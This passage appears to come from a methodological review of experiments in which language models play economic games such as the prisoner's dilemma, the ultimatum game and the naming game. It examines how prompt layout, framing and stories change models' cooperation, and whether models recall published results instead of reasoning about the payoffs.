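Bin Tareaf classifies moral wording as design because it adds an evaluation that the original prompt lacked. This is the better choice, since "exploit" implies a moral judgement that "defect" does not. TRAILS even counts replacing "left" with "Democrat" in a character description as representation, although only "Democrat" names a party. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because Ye and colleagues also ask whether a change matters for the claim under test. They mark the framing of the game as relevant to claims about cooperation and the layout of a persona as irrelevant.

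### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues tested four models on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, in 30 games per condition. Depending on the condition, a model played either a copy of itself or one of four simple programs: always cooperate, always defect, move at random, or tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

The prompt gave the model a persona to adopt, which the researchers wrote as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. The prose version begins "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" and continues with instructions to study the opponent for patterns to exploit and to adjust strategy to gain an advantage "while staying competitive". The bulleted version turns this into four short commands, ending with "Stay strategic and competitive". The table contains the same four commands,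 word for word, next to the labels "Goal", "Observation focus", "Strategy" and "Style".

In the first study, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the prose one. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. The same team's follow-up of October 2026, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives every comparison between the three layouts. The figures are in percentage points of cooperation, and the 95% interval for the first one runs from 62.0 to 88.3:

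| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 23.0% of rounds with the bullets and in 97.0% with the table, although the two prompts differ only in layout and a few labels. This 74-point gap is the clearest evidence in either study that presentation alone can change a result, and the 63-point gap in Claude Haiku 4.5 is almost as clear. The bullets mean nearly the same thing as the prose, but they turn competitiveness from a qualification into a separate command. That might make a model more aggressive, but it would not explain these gaps, because the table contains the same command.

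Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, cooperated equally often with the bullets and the table, and about 36 points more often with the prose. This difference could therefore come from the small changes in wording or from the switch from sentences to commands. DeepSeek V3.2 seemed unaffected in the first study because the headline figure of 1 point compared only prose with bullets. The table lowered its cooperation by a small but statistically significant 7.7 points. All four models now have successors, and these results do not predict how the newer ones will react to a change of layout.

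The program recorded a defection whenever a reply was still unreadable after one retry, the same kind of default that invalidated the profile of Kimi K2. The requested reply format was the same in every condition, so unreadable replies probably don't explain gaps this large. But a change of layout can change how many replies are unreadable, so the share of unreadable replies in each condition should be reported alongside the cooperation rates.

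### The same layouts against other opponents

GPT-5.2 seems to play the same way with the prose persona as with the table when two copies play each other. Against the program that always cooperates, however, it earned 2.00 points more per round with the table. Defecting against such a partner earns exactly 2.00 points more than cooperating, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in nearly every round with the prose persona and defected in nearly every round with the table. Across all four programs, its cooperation rates with the two layouts differed by an average of 59 percentage points. A researcher who compared the layouts only in games between copies would have missed this difference.

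*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* compares how much a model's cooperation changes when the game description switches from prose to bullets, both against programs and between copies of the model. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by 27 points on average against the programs and by 75 between copies. The change was also larger between copies for Claude Haiku 4.5 (78 points, compared with 32 against the programs) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (36, compared with 7), but smaller for DeepSeek V3.2 (1, compared with 10).

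Repeated play can enlarge a small difference in behaviour because one defection provokes others. Suppose a player defects without provocation in 1% of rounds and, once its partner has defected, defects for the rest of the game. Two such players cooperate in about 91% of moves over ten rounds. If unprovoked defections rise to 10%, cooperation falls by about 46 points, to 45%. Against a program that always cooperates, the same change lowers cooperation by only 9 points, from 99% to 90%.

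Such feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. With the table persona, GPT-5.2 defected against the always-cooperating program from the first round, before it had any moves to react to, while two copies with the same persona mostly cooperated from the first round. A likely reason is that the published prompts described the program as an opponent following a fixed policy and the copy as another model with the same prompt framing. This is a content change, and a strategic player could sensibly treat the two opponents differently. The growth from 27 to 75 points therefore reflects both feedback between the players and a difference in what the prompts told them.

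### Moral words, risk words and the format of the history

Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona and described the game in three ways. The standard version names the prisoner's dilemma and labels the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moral version leaves out the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. The risk version describes cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as "riskier but potentially higher reward".

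When copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the moral version of the prompt raised cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard one. In the other models, no two versions differed by more than 9.0 points. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the layout of the persona therefore mattered far more than whether the prompt described defection as exploitation, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

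The risk version's description of the game is questionable. Within a single round, the worst result of defecting is 1 point and the worst result of cooperating is 0, so cooperation is the riskier action. Defection is riskier only because the other player may retaliate later. A model that accepts the prompt's description could therefore misunderstand its position, and a change in behaviour under this version would be weak evidence about attitudes to risk.

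Comparing the two experiments reveals another effect, which the researchers did not set out to test. The moral version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points, so the rate under the standard framing was at most 80.7%. But with the same prose persona, the model cooperated in 98.2% of rounds in the layout experiment. The model is asked for "a reasonable action" in the published base prompt and told to maximise its total points in the standard framing. If the wording caused the difference, two prompts that look equally neutral produced cooperation rates at least 17.5 points apart, almost as far apart as the moral and standard versions.

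The format of the game's history had less effect. The prompt presented past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. For GPT-5.2, the largest difference between formats was 6.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a difference of 13.8 points, but its games varied so much that this was not statistically significant.

### Twelve models, one change at a time

The persona experiment covers four models and one game. Bin Tareaf's SILICA, a single-author preprint from August 2026, contains 9,115 runs of twelve open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) in the seven games for which he collected human anchors.

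Each test starts from the same baseline prompt and changes one feature. The presentation changes are putting the persona in bullets or a table, writing the history in sentences, adding summary statistics, reordering the actions, and giving players names instead of letters. The design changes include moral and risk framings, selfish and prosocial personas, an instruction to reason step by step, a lower temperature, a shorter memory and a different group size. Bin Tareaf compared 10 runs of each changed version with 30 baseline runs. In the dictator, ultimatum, trust and 11–20 games he had only two runs per change, so he describes those results without statistical tests.

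Behaviour shifted significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons after a presentation change (11%) and in 56 of 111 after a design change (50%). This supports the view that models respond more often to content than to form, but three features of the count affect how far it goes:

- Half of the design category does not consist of content changes in the sense used here. A lower temperature gives the model no new information, and a larger group changes the game itself.
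- With only 10 runs per change and a correction for the large number of tests, the method can miss moderate effects. A comparison without a significant shift is not evidence that the model was stable.
- Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same result. This is statistically sensible, but it removes cases in which, for example, a model cooperated in every round under both versions. Both percentages would be lower if he had counted these as stable.

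Some of the eight presentation effects were very large. Qwen3-14B, which had cooperated in 85% of rounds at baseline, lost 58 points when the two actions changed places. Llama 3.1 lost 40 points in the same test. In the naming game, Phi-3 reached a convention in 90% of runs when the persona was written as a sentence and in none when it was written as a table. The table also raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to the public good by 21% of its endowment. The average of 11% understates the effect on these models.

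Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. This instruction fits neither definition, because it contains no facts about the game and no values but changes how the model reaches an answer. An experimenter could easily see it as a neutral aid to good play. Negative results can be just as sensitive to the prompt. Llama 3.1 never formed a convention at baseline but always formed one when given a self-interested persona.

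SILICA's models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf says his results do not establish how frontier models behave. He has released the transcripts and code, but no second analyst has independently checked the work. The experiments with GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are therefore important separate evidence that layout also has large effects on more capable commercial models.

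### The same payoffs in different stories

Other experimenters deliberately change the content by putting a game into a story. In 2024, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four games in five settings, with 300 decisions for each combination. The prompt stated the payoffs, so they did not depend on the story.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates for two settings off the published charts. One setting is a business meeting between chief executives, and the other is a conversation between friends who want to find a compromise. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no models themselves, so the figures are approximate. These are GPT-4's rates:

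| Game | Action that earns a player the most | Business | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect, whatever the other does | 0% | 98.7% |
| Snowdrift (also called Chicken) | The opposite of the other's action | 0% | 99.0% |
| Stag hunt | The same as the other's action | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| Prisoner's delight | Cooperate, whatever the other does | 100% | 100% |

In the business setting, GPT-4's choices varied with the payoffs. It always defected in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperated in the prisoner's delight. In the friendly setting, it cooperated almost every time in all four games. The story about friends may have given the model a different goal, in which the other player's points counted too. The setting nearly implies this goal, since friends who are looking for a compromise have already agreed not to exploit each other. Comparing behaviour across games is useful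 even with models this old, because it can separate a change of goal from a failure to understand the payoffs.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues turn such comparisons into a robustness score. For cooperation rates *p* and *q* under two descriptions, the score is

*R* = 1 − [*H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2],

where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) measures how unpredictable a choice with probability *x* is. The score is 1 if the two rates are equal and 0 if the model always cooperates under one description and never under the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 gets about 0.05. GPT-3.5, whose cooperation rose only from 8.7% to 32.3%, gets about 0.94. (The researchers also report scores with every effect reduced by 30%. They chose this figure as a stress test and did not estimate it from the data, so the original rates are more informative.)

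A high robustness score does not show that a model plays well, since a model that ignored the prompt altogether would score a perfect 1. In the prisoner's delight, where cooperation always gives the higher payoff, GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19% of games framed as business meetings and 43% of those framed as conversations between friends. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also treat robustness as separate from strategic competence.

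### Stories without numbers

Stories that leave out the payoffs read more like real situations, but the experimenter has to show that they still describe the intended game. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 short stories for each combination of a topic, a real or imaginary world, and a relationship between the players. Each story was supposed to contain a single-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then read every story twice, once with the labels A and B swapped, and chose an action each time.

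The relationship between the players clearly affected cooperation. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral partners in 61% and with enemies in 44%. The other two models, Claude and Llama, also cooperated more with allies than with neutral partners, by 12 and 5 percentage points respectively. Setting the story in a real or an imaginary world hardly changed average cooperation, but it made a large difference within topics. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of cases when the world was real and 37% when it was imaginary.

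Robinson and Burden told the story-writing model not to state the payoffs, to avoid memorised answers. This makes it hard to know whether the payoffs stayed the same. In one story, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible conditions for loans. If both choose strict conditions, they achieve moderate success. If only the World Bank chooses flexible ones, its reputation gets a short-term boost. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if the World Bank's head values this boost more than moderate success. Otherwise each side does best by matching the other, and cooperation may be the profitable choice. Similarly, a story about allies may lead a model to assume that betrayal has bad consequences that the payoff table leaves out.

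Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, control this more closely. Their benchmark contains 1,535 high-stakes stories, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, and each story ranks the outcomes in words. In one about autonomous weapons, a defence minister describes building them alone as "my best outcome" and being the only one to stop as "by far my worst case". GPT-5.1 wrote and screened the stories. The researchers then checked the numerical payoffs and found the correct order for the intended game in 1,530 stories. Two people sorted 30 of the stories into six types of game from the text alone and agreed on 26.

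Fifteen models responded very differently to these stories. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Both chose correctly in all 28 control stories, which had no conflict of interest, so Grok's low rate probably doesn't come from a general inability to read the stories. Every model saw the same stories, so the stories alone can't explain the gap. Models can therefore differ greatly even where framing matters, although the size of this gap might change with other stories.

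Translating a prompt also changes the game's description, and it is hard to place in either category. The payoffs stay the same, but words such as "fair" or "defect" rarely have exact equivalents, and the language may suggest where the players live and which customs apply. A difference in behaviour between English and Chinese prompts is therefore not enough to show that a model is sensitive to presentation. Using neutral letters for the actions removes one source of the problem, but people who speak both languages still need to compare the rest of the text carefully.

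### Does sensitivity to framing invalidate a test?

One argument is that two descriptions with the same payoffs describe the same game, so if a model cooperates at very different rates under them, the two rates cannot both measure how cooperative it is. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues apply a version of this standard in arguing that strategic agents should respond primarily to the incentives and information in the game.

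Experiments with people would also fail this test. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under different names. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recount that people cooperated at different rates depending on whether the name suggested a community or a market. Psychologists usually think the name helps people work out what kind of situation they are in, and few would conclude that the experiment measured nothing.

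A name or a story can do this by changing what a player expects from the other. Take a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Suppose that a player dislikes exploiting people, so that defecting against a cooperator feels like a loss of 3 points. The player can then expect

3*q* from cooperating, and (5 − 3)*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from defecting.

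Cooperation is the better choice if *q*, the probability the player assigns to the other player cooperating, is greater than 1/2. If a story about business leads the player to expect cooperation with probability 0.3, and a story about friends raises this to 0.8, the player will defect in the first and cooperate in the second. The payoffs and the player's values are the same in both stories, so a shift in the cooperation rate from 0% to 100% is compatible with a stable disposition.

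This defence fails for a player who cares only about its own points. Defection then earns more points for every value of *q*, so nothing the player infers from a story about the other player can make cooperation the better choice in a single round. If the prompt states the payoffs and tells the model to maximise its own points, switching to cooperation in a friendly story is a strategic error. In a repeated game, the switch may not be an error, because the partner may reciprocate.

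An experimenter can test whether expectations explain a framing effect by stating in both stories how often the other player has cooperated in the past. If the difference in behaviour between the stories disappears, they probably worked by changing what the model expected. If it remains, the story may have changed the model's goal, or the model may associate certain words with certain actions. Asking the model to predict the other player's move is less conclusive, since GPT-4 predicted moves correctly in the Battle of the Sexes but did not use those predictions to choose its own.

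Whether sensitivity to framing counts against a test also depends on the claim. If a model serves as a surrogate for people, it should show framing effects in the same direction and of roughly the same size as people do. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found that people's cooperation depended on what the game was called, so a surrogate that cooperated equally often under every name would fail to reproduce their result. But a model is not a valid surrogate just because both it and people respond to framing. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, moral wording raised cooperation in GPT-5.2 but had no significant effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at most one of these patterns can match a given human sample.

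If a model's behaviour changes with the content of the game, the disposition attributed to it was usually described too broadly. GPT-4o's results support the claim that it cooperates more with allies than with enemies in stories of this type. A single figure for its cooperativeness would mostly depend on how many allies and enemies the experimenter put into the stories, so the results don't support one.

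Sensitivity to presentation can't be interpreted that way. Calling GPT-5.2 cooperative doesn't mean that it cooperates when its instructions are in a table and defects when the same instructions are in bullets. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because people might infer a little from layout, since a table can look more technical than a list. Researchers could check this by giving both versions to human players. Without evidence that people also read the two versions differently, a gap of 74 points is a fault in the measurement.

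Ye and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so they tested the moral wording only with the prose persona, where it raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points. With the bulleted persona, which lowered cooperation to 23%, the same wording might have a larger effect, a smaller one or none. The prose and table layouts gave almost equal results when copies of the model played each other but opposite results against a cooperative program, so the effect of one feature clearly can depend on another. A claim about how moral wording affects GPT-5.2 would need a test with at least two layouts of the persona.

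Many researchers rotate the order and labels of the actions and average the results, as Robinson and Burden did with A and B. This stops the order from favouring one action, but the average can hide how much the order affects behaviour. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of rounds with one order and 27% with the other, which averages to 56%, a rate seen with neither order. Researchers should report the spread across presentations as well as the average. Averaging over different stories is harder to defend, because the result depends on which stories the experimenter chose.

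A new description can also change whether a model recognises the game. In the study by Ye and colleagues, only the standard version contained the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", so the moral version both removed a cue to the published literature and added moral words. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Robinson and Burden found that recognition alone does not determine how a model plays. When models mentioned in their explanations that a story was a prisoner's dilemma, their choices varied just as much from one context to another.

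## Is the model playing the game or repeating published results?

Language models are trained on huge collections of text, which very probably include textbooks and research articles on every canonical game. Removing a game's name from the prompt does not change that training. Contamination is the presence of a game, its solution or its published human results in the training data. It is a rival explanation for almost any finding in this field, because the model may have repeated a move described in its training data, regardless of the payoffs in the prompt.

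### Three things a model can recall

A model may recall the theoretical solution, which is the equilibrium that a textbook derives. It may recall the typical human result, such as the average offer. Or it may recall the storyline of an experiment, meaning the events for which the experiment is known and the lesson that writers draw from them. In the ultimatum game, with 100 points to divide, these lead to different moves:

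| What the model recalls | Its offer as proposer | Its reply to an offer of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical solution | 1 point, or even 0 | Accept |
| Typical human result | About 40, varying between games | Reject in some games, accept in others |
| Storyline: people refuse unfair offers | 50 | Reject every time |

(The last row assumes the usual moral of the story. A model that took on the part of the greedy proposer would make a low offer instead.)

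A researcher who compares a model only with the equilibrium can therefore miss the other two kinds of recall. None of the twelve models that Bin Tareaf tested came near the minimum offer. Three offered 50 points with almost no variation between runs, and Qwen2.5-14B offered 40 just as consistently. An offer of 40 matches the human average, but the model's offers lacked the spread found in a group of people. Recall of a published mean would produce this pattern, although 40 is also a round number that a model might choose for other reasons, and a model could offer an even split without having read any published results. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, as in the theoretical solution, but its own offers averaged 22, so no single row of the table fits its play in both roles.

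### Why a disguise does not work

Contamination is easier to study in a question-and-answer benchmark, where each item has a fixed wording and a correct answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searches the web for the questions, measures how much accuracy falls when they are reworded, and tests whether models have stored their content. Rewording lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on law questions but only 2.1 on history questions. A large fall suggests that a model had partly learned the wording instead of the subject.

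Games have no correct answer, so rewording a game can't reveal recall by making the model get the answer wrong. If cooperation falls, the cause may be the new framing rather than a failure to recognise the game from the literature. A model that cooperates as before may still recognise the game.

A model's knowledge of a game is also tied more to the game's structure than to its wording. If an experimenter calls the actions J and F, replaces points with kilograms of fish and turns the players into two villages, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma as long as the payoffs keep their order. A player has to understand that order to play well, so the experimenter cannot hide it from a competent player without changing the game.

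Models recognise most of these experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version revised in September 2026, reports an audit of 576 simulations with language models. The researchers gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer its goal. The models were right in 65.2% of all cases, about 84% of those involving strategic games, and about 95% of those involving ultimatum and dictator games. The figure for coordination games was lower, at about 63%, but the audit contains only eight such studies.

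These rates overstate how much the models remember. Instructions for dividing 100 points with someone who may refuse make the topic fairly clear even to a reader who has never heard of the ultimatum game. An earlier pilot with older models gave a rate of 50.8%, and the researchers take the increase as a sign that the problem grows with capability. However, the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two rates come from different sets of studies as well as different models.

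### Testing memory directly

A more direct approach is to ask a model for something it could know only from the source. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* with the 11–20 money-request game, which they chose because it is less famous than older games that test the same kind of reasoning. They ran eight models in 1,000 separate sessions each. Apart from GPT-3.5, the advanced models mostly asked for 20 or 19, whereas people most often ask for 17.

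The models could not reproduce the instructions of the 11–20 game, but they generally recited those of the classic games perfectly. In one of these classic games, the beauty contest, earlier researchers had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people. Recall of published results could explain why models looked human in the beauty contest but not in the 11–20 game. However, the games may also differ in difficulty, and a model can learn an experiment's results without being able to recite its instructions.

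Gao and colleagues also put examples of human choices in the prompt or let the models retrieve them, but this made the models' choices only slightly more human. They reproduced the distribution of human choices only by fine-tuning GPT-4o, that is, training it further, on the published results. Training on published results can therefore produce human-like play, as the contamination hypothesis requires.

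All eight models are now old, and the game is no longer obscure. In Bin Tareaf's experiments with the Qwen3 family, the gap between the models' choices and the human ones shrank steadily as the models got larger. Matching the human distribution would require moving the smallest model's choices by an average of 5.7 points each, compared with 0.6 points for the largest model. Larger models may reason better about the other player, but they may also memorize more of their training data, which by the time Qwen3 appeared could have included the article by Gao and colleagues. A close match to human choices therefore can't show whether the cause is better reasoning or memorization.

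*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 258 experiments on human judgement, provides a much broader test. The researchers showed the experimental materials to models without internet access and asked for the title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5. The open-weight models almost never did. For the two Gemini models and Claude, the researchers also checked whether more accurate titles went with closer matches to human answers. The correlations were between 0.10 and 0.12, and none was statistically significant.

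This is decent evidence that recall of the source is not the main reason for the match with human data in that collection. A small effect is still possible, since with about 150 experiments, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.05 to 0.26. Exact titles are also hard to remember, and *CogGym* contains no repeated games. For a canonical game, a more direct test would be to ask the model for the published distribution of human choices and compare its answer with how it plays.

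### The dispute over the naming game

Researchers have argued about recall most thoroughly in the case of the naming game, where players meet in random pairs and try to choose the same name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*, ran it with groups of 24 copies of the same model, using three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each meeting, the prompt listed ten letters as possible names, newly shuffled for each player, and showed the player's last five results. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds against one "Player 2" and did not mention a group. Every model's groups still agreed on a single name, and three of the four models did so within 15 rounds of play.

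Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, reply that the models may simply have reproduced what they had read about such games. Their argument has three steps:

1. The models recognise a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice.
2. They know that a player should repeat a choice that has just succeeded.
3. They know that such games end in agreement, so they bring it about.

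To test this, Barrie and Törnberg gave the game description to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". They used GPT-4.1 to sort the answers and checked the results by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted how the game would converge.

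In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and his co-authors accept the first step of the data-leakage argument, that models may recognise the game. The probe's wording makes recognition easier, though, because asking whether something resembles an existing theory suggests that it does.

The second step also describes play accurately. In a version with only two names, M and Q, Llama 3.1 kept a name after a match in 99.4% of cases. Barrie and Törnberg object that the program caused this by removing the other names from a player's list after a match. The reply defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game. The published probabilities weaken the objection. After a match on M, Llama 3.1 still chose Q about 1% of the time, so both names must have been available in that test.

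But repeating a successful name cannot by itself produce a convention. After a mismatch, Llama 3.1 switched to its partner's name in 97.3% of cases. If every player always did this, and always kept its name after a match, mismatched players would trade names and the number of players using each name would never change. A group that started with 12 players using M and 12 using Q would still have 12 of each after any number of rounds.

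Agreement has to come from departures from these two rules, and the researchers measured some of them. When a player who has just matched on M mismatches with one who has just matched on Q, the first switches to Q with probability 0.841 and the second switches to M with probability 0.936. The expected number of M users in the pair rises from 1 to 0.159 + 0.936 = 1.095, so such meetings push the group slightly towards M. Llama 3.1 had no significant preference between the two letters before it had any history, and it is hard to see from which published result it could have learned to treat them differently after a mismatch.

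The third step is the weakest. Flint Ashery and co-authors asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. That answer largely repeats the prompt, but the models also had only the prompt to go on during the game. When GPT-4.1 predicted rapid convergence in Barrie and Törnberg's probe, it was describing two partners who find a common choice and stick to it. If every pair in a group did that, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would not agree.

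Later work gives a stronger reason to doubt that foresight matters. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces the live models with fixed probabilities of choosing each of two names, given what a player remembers. The probabilities come from four language models, and simulations that use them closely reproduce the results of simulations with the live models. The simulated players have no foresight, so a group can reach agreement without any player expecting it. However, text about coordination games may have helped shape the probabilities.

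The reply also argues that the names are equivalent, so there is no correct answer to recall. The names have equal payoffs, but the models don't always treat them as equivalent. When players could choose from the whole alphabet, the group always settled on A, because individual models strongly preferred A from the start. The argument is stronger for M and Q and for random six-character strings, where the researchers first ruled out an initial preference and groups still reached agreement. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) describes a similar check of its letters, using 2,000 prompts with no history. The check is sensible, but it can miss a preference that appears only once players have a history, as the preference for M did.

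Finally, the reply cites an experiment with committed minorities, in which players who always used another name overturned the convention once there were enough of them. This result rules out a model that recites a fixed ending, but not one that follows a simple rule from its training, because a player who switches after a mismatch will abandon the old name if it keeps meeting users of the new one. The reply goes too far in claiming that a player who knew the best strategy would have kept the old name, since keeping it is no longer the best strategy after several mismatches.

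The size of the minority needed to succeed is more informative than the fact that it succeeded. That size ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the name. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven models, and none of the estimates fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. If the groups were repeating the human result, their thresholds should have been closer to that range.

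Barrie and Törnberg are therefore right that agreement alone is weak evidence, since a recalled habit of repeating successful choices could contribute to it. Recall is a much weaker explanation for the uneven treatment of M and Q and the size of the minorities. The disagreement is also partly about the word "emergent". The reply calls a convention emergent if it arises from local incentives without central control, wherever the players learned their habits. Barrie and Törnberg don't count behaviour that models learned from reports of earlier experiments as a new finding about self-organisation.

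The reply does not claim that every game is equally safe from this problem. A footnote describes informal tests from early 2024 in which most models, when asked, said they had based their ultimatum-game choices on the existing literature. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but the concession is sensible because the human result in this game is so well known.

### Shuffling the names

Bin Tareaf's own naming game had a flaw that the original experiment had avoided. Every player saw the ten names in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable replies with the first name on the list. Six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest his criterion can detect one. He had kept full records for five of them, and in all five the players matched on the first name in each of the first 20 meetings. He initially concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than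 negotiating one.

Bin Tareaf then gave each player its own order of the names and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Seven of the eight models in this control still formed a convention in every run. Five of them needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50, and Gemma-2 needed 250 instead of 130, so these six took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Bin Tareaf reports no change in time for the seventh, R1-Distill, although his summary gives the same slowdown for all seven. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, formed a convention in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before.

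For the five fastest models, the ratios understate the change, because the criterion requires 50 meetings even if the players agree from the start. A convention detected at meeting 75 had mostly formed by about meeting 25. The shared order had therefore hidden a short period of adjustment, in which each of the 24 players had about two meetings.

The control settles that the order of the list caused much of the instant agreement, and that the players could still coordinate without it. The six slower models settled on the same name as before, which suggests that they also shared a favourite letter. Such a preference can do a great deal. If each player independently picks the favourite with probability *f* and otherwise picks one of the other nine names at random, two players match with probability

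*f*² + (1 − *f*)²/9.

With no favourite (*f* = 0.1), this is 10%. With *f* = 0.975, it is 95%, which is enough to meet the criterion on average even if no player learns anything from another.

The control does not settle whether the models were recalling the naming game. Shuffling the list leaves the game as recognisable as before, and a model could learn to favour A from almost any text. The change also corrected both the order of the names and the treatment of unreadable replies, so their separate effects are unknown. The times are rough because there were only three runs per model. Flint Ashery and his co-authors randomised the order from the beginning, so a fixed order cannot explain their results.

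### From recognition to the move

A model that recognises a game may copy the published move, apply a remembered method for solving such games to the payoffs in the prompt, or not use what it knows. A recognition probe cannot show which of these happened, because it only tests what the model can say about the game when asked.

If models usually chose their moves by recalling published results, those that recognise a game should play it differently from those that don't. Bin Tareaf asked his models outside the game whether they could name the experiment, and their answers predicted none of the behaviour he measured. This is consistent with the weak correlations in *CogGym*. Models could still be relying on recall, however, since a model may imitate a result whose source it cannot name.

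To show that recall caused a move, researchers have to intervene. They could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the literature on the game, but few researchers control the training data of a large model. It is easier to change the payoffs so that the published move is no longer the profitable one.

Researchers who study people face a milder form of the problem. Barrie and Törnberg cite Carter and Irons (1991) for the finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites an experiment by Orne (1959) in which the expected effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. A student who learned in a lecture how to find an equilibrium still has a strategic skill if she finds the right one when the payoffs change, but not if she gives the textbook answer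 to a game that it doesn't fit.

A disposition can also be taught. Someone who learned from years of studying economics to defect whenever it pays is disposed to defect, and so is a model that acquired the tendency from articles about games. The researcher still has to show that the tendency appears in situations that do not resemble the articles.

Prior knowledge is the most serious problem when a model stands in for ordinary participants. An experimenter who wants people without training in game theory can exclude economics students or compare them with everyone else. But every commercial model has been trained on the literature, so its agreement with a famous human result is weak evidence that it could have predicted that result before it was published.

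## What do altered and newly invented games reveal?

A model that repeats what it has read should keep making the published move even after the experimenter changes the game so that another move has a higher payoff. Several tests use this idea by altering a standard game or inventing a new one. The more the game differs from the published one, the more kinds of recall the test can expose, but the less researchers know about how people would play it.

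| Change | Example | Recall that it can expose | Recall that it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | Actions called "blue" and "yellow" | A move tied to the game's name or vocabulary | A move tied to the order of the payoffs |
| Shifted numbers | Requests from 1 to 10 instead of 11 to 20 | A remembered number | A remembered rule, such as asking for one less than the maximum |
| Divergent payoffs | Rejecting an offer pays 40 points | A remembered move that no longer pays | A remembered method for finding the best move |
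| Generated games | Payoff tables or card games drawn at random | A remembered solution to a particular game | Knowledge of similar games |
| Wholly new games | Rules with no close published relative | Knowledge of that type of game | General strategic knowledge |

### New labels and shifted numbers

The mildest change is to hide the name of the game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), models played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma by choosing between blue and yellow. The prompt gave the payoffs in points but left out prisons, crimes and the name of the game, because the researchers wanted to avoid bias from models recognising it. The audit for *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests that a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs.

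Removing the story as well can make recall easier, because textbooks usually present the prisoner's dilemma as a bare table of payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with nothing but the payoffs, the vast majority of the models defected, which is the equilibrium choice. When the researchers added payoffs to their stories for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium choices rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models, and choices that were best for the two players together fell by 10.6 points. The models may have recalled the textbook answer or worked out that defection always earns more, which takes only two comparisons.

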